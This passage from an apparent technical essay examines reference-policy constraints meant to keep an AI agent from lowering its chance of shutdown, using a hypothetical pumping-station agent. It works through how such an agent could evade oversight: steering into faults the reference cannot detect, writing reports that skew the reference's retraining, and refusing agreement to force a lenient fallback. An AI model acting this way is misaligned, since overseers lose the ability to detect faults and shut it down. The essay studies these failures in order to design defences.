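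In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) updated an image generator's reference every 32 steps without any limit, and the generator lost its ability to produce plausible pictures. They think the reference deteriorated along with the model and so stopped restraining it. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes a similar danger for language models, where training can continue in a biased direction once the reference is no longer reliable.

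Kang and colleagues solved this by freezing the reference once it had moved a set distance from the original model. Automated judges rated the generator's pictures above the original model's 69% of the time with a fixed reference and 77% of the time with the limited updates. Resetting the reference to the original whenever it moved too far gave almost no improvement over the fixed reference.

Medical researchers call the cumulative problem "biocreep". It occurs when a slightly inferior treatment passes a trial and becomes the standard for the next one. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises this concern about coronary stents and heart valves, where researchers may test each generation only against the previous one and allow it to be somewhat worse.

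Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, estimated how well the margins in 174 trials protect against accepting worse treatments. They simulated each trial 10,000 times and calculated how often a treatment that passed was worse than the existing one. If 69% of new treatments start out worse, an average of 52% of those that pass are still worse. If only half start out worse, the figure is 36%. The trials remove only some of the inferior treatments, and the result depends heavily on which treatments researchers submit. Developers who favour agents that rarely stop would likewise be submitting mostly agents that are worse than the reference policy.

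The remedy is to keep the first reference in the comparison. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin partly on the existing drug's original results against placebo, so that small losses can't accumulate unnoticed. For the pumping station, a rule could require each version to stay within 0.02 of its predecessor and within 0.05 of the original script. Two steps of 0.02 in the same direction would pass, but a third would fail because it would bring the total change to 0.06.

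The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models already uses comparison with a reference model. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers who sign the code need not publish certain safety summaries for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer". The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that they can also skip independent external evaluation by showing that a model is similarly safe to one that already complies. The information needed for the comparison usually exists only for models from the same developer, so most developers will compare a new model with one of their own. A rule of this kind has to require that the comparison model went through the full assessment itself, to prevent a long chain of models that were each compared only with the one before.

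### Steering into situations the reference doesn't cover

An agent can pass every case-by-case comparison with the reference policy and still make its shutdown less likely by changing which cases arise. Suppose the reference policy is a script that reports faults at a pumping station. Overseers who read its reports stop the station on 90% of days with a valve fault, but on only 3% of days with a crack in the pump housing, which the script has no sensor to detect.

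The agent could run the pumps at a speed that spares the valve but strains the housing. If 80% of the faults then occur in the housing, overseers will stop the station on 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.03, or about 20%, of fault days. The agent can still send exactly the reports the script would send, and so show a gap of zero in both kinds of case. Training could easily produce this behaviour, because an agent rewarded for pumping does better when nobody hears about the faults.

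A reference policy that writes nonsense in an unfamiliar situation can be gamed in the same way as one that writes nothing. If overseers have learned to ignore its confused reports, *r* is low, and the agent can be nearly as unhelpful as the reference policy and still pass.

Running the reference from the start of the deployment would reveal the agent's choice of speed, because under the script most faults would have been in the valve. A stepwise comparison would miss it because it starts with the housing already cracked. However, Lindner and colleagues warn that when small changes have large consequences, two runs soon differ in almost everything, so ordinary actions look like major impacts. They suggest comparing probabilities instead of individual histories. The shutdown constraint already does this, but a simulation from the start must still predict months of wear accurately.

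Where that isn't feasible, developers can list in advance the situations in which the reference is competent. In any other situation, matching the reference would not count as a pass, and the agent would have to show overseers the raw readings and ask what to do. Lindner and colleagues propose a similar approach for impact penalties, in which an unusually large deviation could prompt a request for the designer's feedback instead of a penalty. They also mention testing trading systems on past market data and deliberately extreme inputs. Testing the script this way would have revealed the missing sensor.

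The list works only if something other than the agent determines which situation the station is in. Otherwise the agent can describe a cracked housing as ordinary wear. The list also can't cover everything, and the reference is weakest when something unforeseen happens, which is also when an agent can exploit an imitator's uncertainty.

### Changing what the reference learns from

A script stays the same unless someone edits it, but an imitation policy depends on the records that developers use to train it. Suppose the reference imitates human operators, whose reports lead to shutdown with probability 0.20. The developers retrain it regularly on recent reports from the station's archive, and the agent wrote a share *s* of those reports. If the agent always uses its full tolerance, each retraining gives

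new *r* = (1 − *s*) × 0.20 + *s* × (old *r* − 0.02)

The reference has moved toward the agent, which can then move further from the operators. The process settles when the new and old values are equal:

| Share of the reports written by the agent | Reference (*r*) | Agent (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 80% | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.00 |

If the agent writes half of the reports in the archive, its total shift from the operators doubles from 0.02 to 0.04. If it writes nine-tenths of them, it can eliminate shutdown while staying within 0.02 of its reference. If it wrote every report, retraining would be the same as replacing the reference with each release.

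The agent can also influence a simulation of the overseers, as in the earlier example of the Friday interviews, if the people developers study have been reading the agent's notes. Similarly, when patients in a medical trial switch to the other group's treatment, the two groups look more alike. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch, the chance of wrongly passing an inferior treatment can rise from the intended 2.5% to as much as 10%.

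There seems to be no published experiment in which an agent changed a shutdown reference this way. The defence is fairly simple in principle. Developers should train the reference only on records from before the agent arrived, or on records from a separate station whose staff never read the agent's reports. They need to label each report with its author and keep the agent from editing the labels. Someone should also check for indirect copying, because operators who work beside the agent may pick up its phrases.

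### Forcing the reference to take over

Some designs put a default policy in control whenever two parties disagree. Either party can then get the default's effects by refusing to agree.

Wentworth and Lorell, two AI alignment researchers, proposed a design of this type for the shutdown problem. Their agent contains two subagents with separate goals. One pursues the ordinary task and plans as if nobody will press the shutdown button, while the other has a goal that favours shutdown and plans as if somebody will. Each assumes that nothing can affect whether the button is pressed, which is meant to remove any reason to manipulate it.

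Both subagents must approve every action, and if either vetoes, the agent takes a default action. The task subagent is certain that the button won't be pressed, and the shutdown subagent is certain that it will be, so both agree that control afterwards should depend on whether it is pressed. Until then, the veto protects the option of shutting down. If the task subagent proposed building a second machine that doesn't respond to the button, the shutdown subagent would veto the proposal because it would expect to do better under the default action.

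Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the default action is hard to choose. Doing nothing is the obvious candidate because the default should be acceptable to people, but a subagent whose goal is shutdown might consider no other action better. It would then veto every proposal, and the agent would never do any work. Wentworth and Lorell's argument assumes that the default is not the best outcome for either subagent, but they don't explain how to ensure this.

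One reader suggested adding a second way of doing nothing, which would require both subagents' consent and give the shutdown subagent a small bonus, so that it would have something to gain from an agreement. Another reader thought that choosing the default was almost certainly as hard as the original problem. The default affects the outcome even when it is neither subagent's first choice, because neither will accept less than it would get by refusing. Making the default better for one subagent strengthens that subagent's bargaining position.

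A scripted controller can cause the same trouble when it serves as the fallback. Suppose the agent and a separate monitoring program must agree on each report, and the script takes over if they can't. The monitor detects the crack in the housing and accepts only reports that mention it, and such a report would lead to shutdown with probability 0.5. If the agent refuses to agree, the script reports that all readings are normal, and the probability falls to 0.03. Comparing the agent with the reference policy shows no interference, because the script that wrote the report is the reference policy.

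Showing the overseers both rejected drafts would remove this advantage. It would also give a party that wants a needless stop a way to alarm the overseers, so before adopting the fallback, developers have to work out what each party would gain from it. They should also count how often each party refuses, and treat a deliberate refusal as one of the agent's own actions when they calculate *p*.

### Freezing, outside selection and several references

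The simplest general defence is to freeze the reference and publish it before training begins. The published version has to include the model, prompt, tools, sampling settings, tolerance and test situations. This prevents a developer from changing the reference after seeing the agent's results. The developer can still choose a lenient reference at the start, since tests of the previous agent give a good idea of how lenient it must be for the next one to pass. Publication also reveals the reference's gaps, and later agents might learn about them from their training text.

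An outside body with no stake in the result could choose the reference instead. It would need enough access to test the candidates itself, or it would have to rely on the developer's figures. It could also be too cautious and pick a reference so quick to cause shutdown that no useful agent could match it.

Requiring the agent to pass against several references looks like a way to avoid depending on one choice. For the three candidates at the pumping station, with a tolerance of 0.02, the requirements are:

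| Reference | *r* | Two-sided rule | One-sided rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.12 | 0.10 to 0.14 | 0.10 or more |
| Earlier system | 0.16 | 0.14 to 0.18 | 0.14 or more |
| Scripted controller | 0.24 | 0.22 to 0.26 | 0.22 or more |

No probability passes all three two-sided tests. An agent with a probability of exactly 0.14 passes the first two but falls far below the range the third allows. The developer would have to raise the tolerance to 0.06 before any agent could pass all three, and then only an agent with a probability of exactly 0.18 would pass. No agent can pass every test when two references differ by more than twice the tolerance.

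The one-sided rule permits any value of 0.22 or higher. The strictest reference sets the limit, so a developer gains nothing by adding lenient ones. When the references are compared case by case, they can also cover each other's gaps. If the earlier system would have mentioned the crack in the housing, the agent is no longer excused for staying silent because the script would have. But an agent that raised a false alarm every day would also pass, so the developer may need a separate upper limit on alarms for days without a fault. A set of references also fails if they are all lenient or all miss the same fault.

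Training against several references can also be unstable if they differ too much from the model being trained, as *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) found. The paper's method uses the starting model as one reference and limits how far the others may differ from it. That seems sensible for improving a chatbot, but here it would weaken a strict reference whenever the starting model was lenient. Testing the model against the unaltered references after training is safer.

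Any fixed reference also goes out of date. The station may install new pumps for which the script has no rules, or hire overseers who respond to its alarms differently. Medical researchers face the same problem when they rely on old comparisons with placebo. *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* explains that a treatment's advantage over placebo may be smaller today than when researchers last measured it, so a margin based on the old figure can be wrong.

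Developers can partly address this by freezing the policy but measuring *r* again. If overseers would now stop the station with probability 0.15 under the old script, the recorded 0.24 is out of date. But the agent's own reports may have caused the decline, so developers should also measure *r* with overseers who have never worked with the agent.

New equipment is a harder problem, because the old policy may have nothing useful to report about it. Research on DPO gives another reason to update the reference policy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the penalty for departing from a fixed reference grows as a model improves, until it prevents further progress. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) warns that a fixed reference can cap performance. A constraint on shutdown alone leaves more room for improvement than a penalty on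 all behaviour, but it could also prevent progress if better work requires different reports.

The reference will eventually need replacing, and what prompts a review affects how easily a developer can game the decision. If the outside body reviews the reference on fixed dates or when the equipment changes, the developer has less control over the result than if a failed test is enough to start a review. The new reference should go through the same assessment as the first, because comparing it only with the old one would restart the chain in which each reference is judged against the last.
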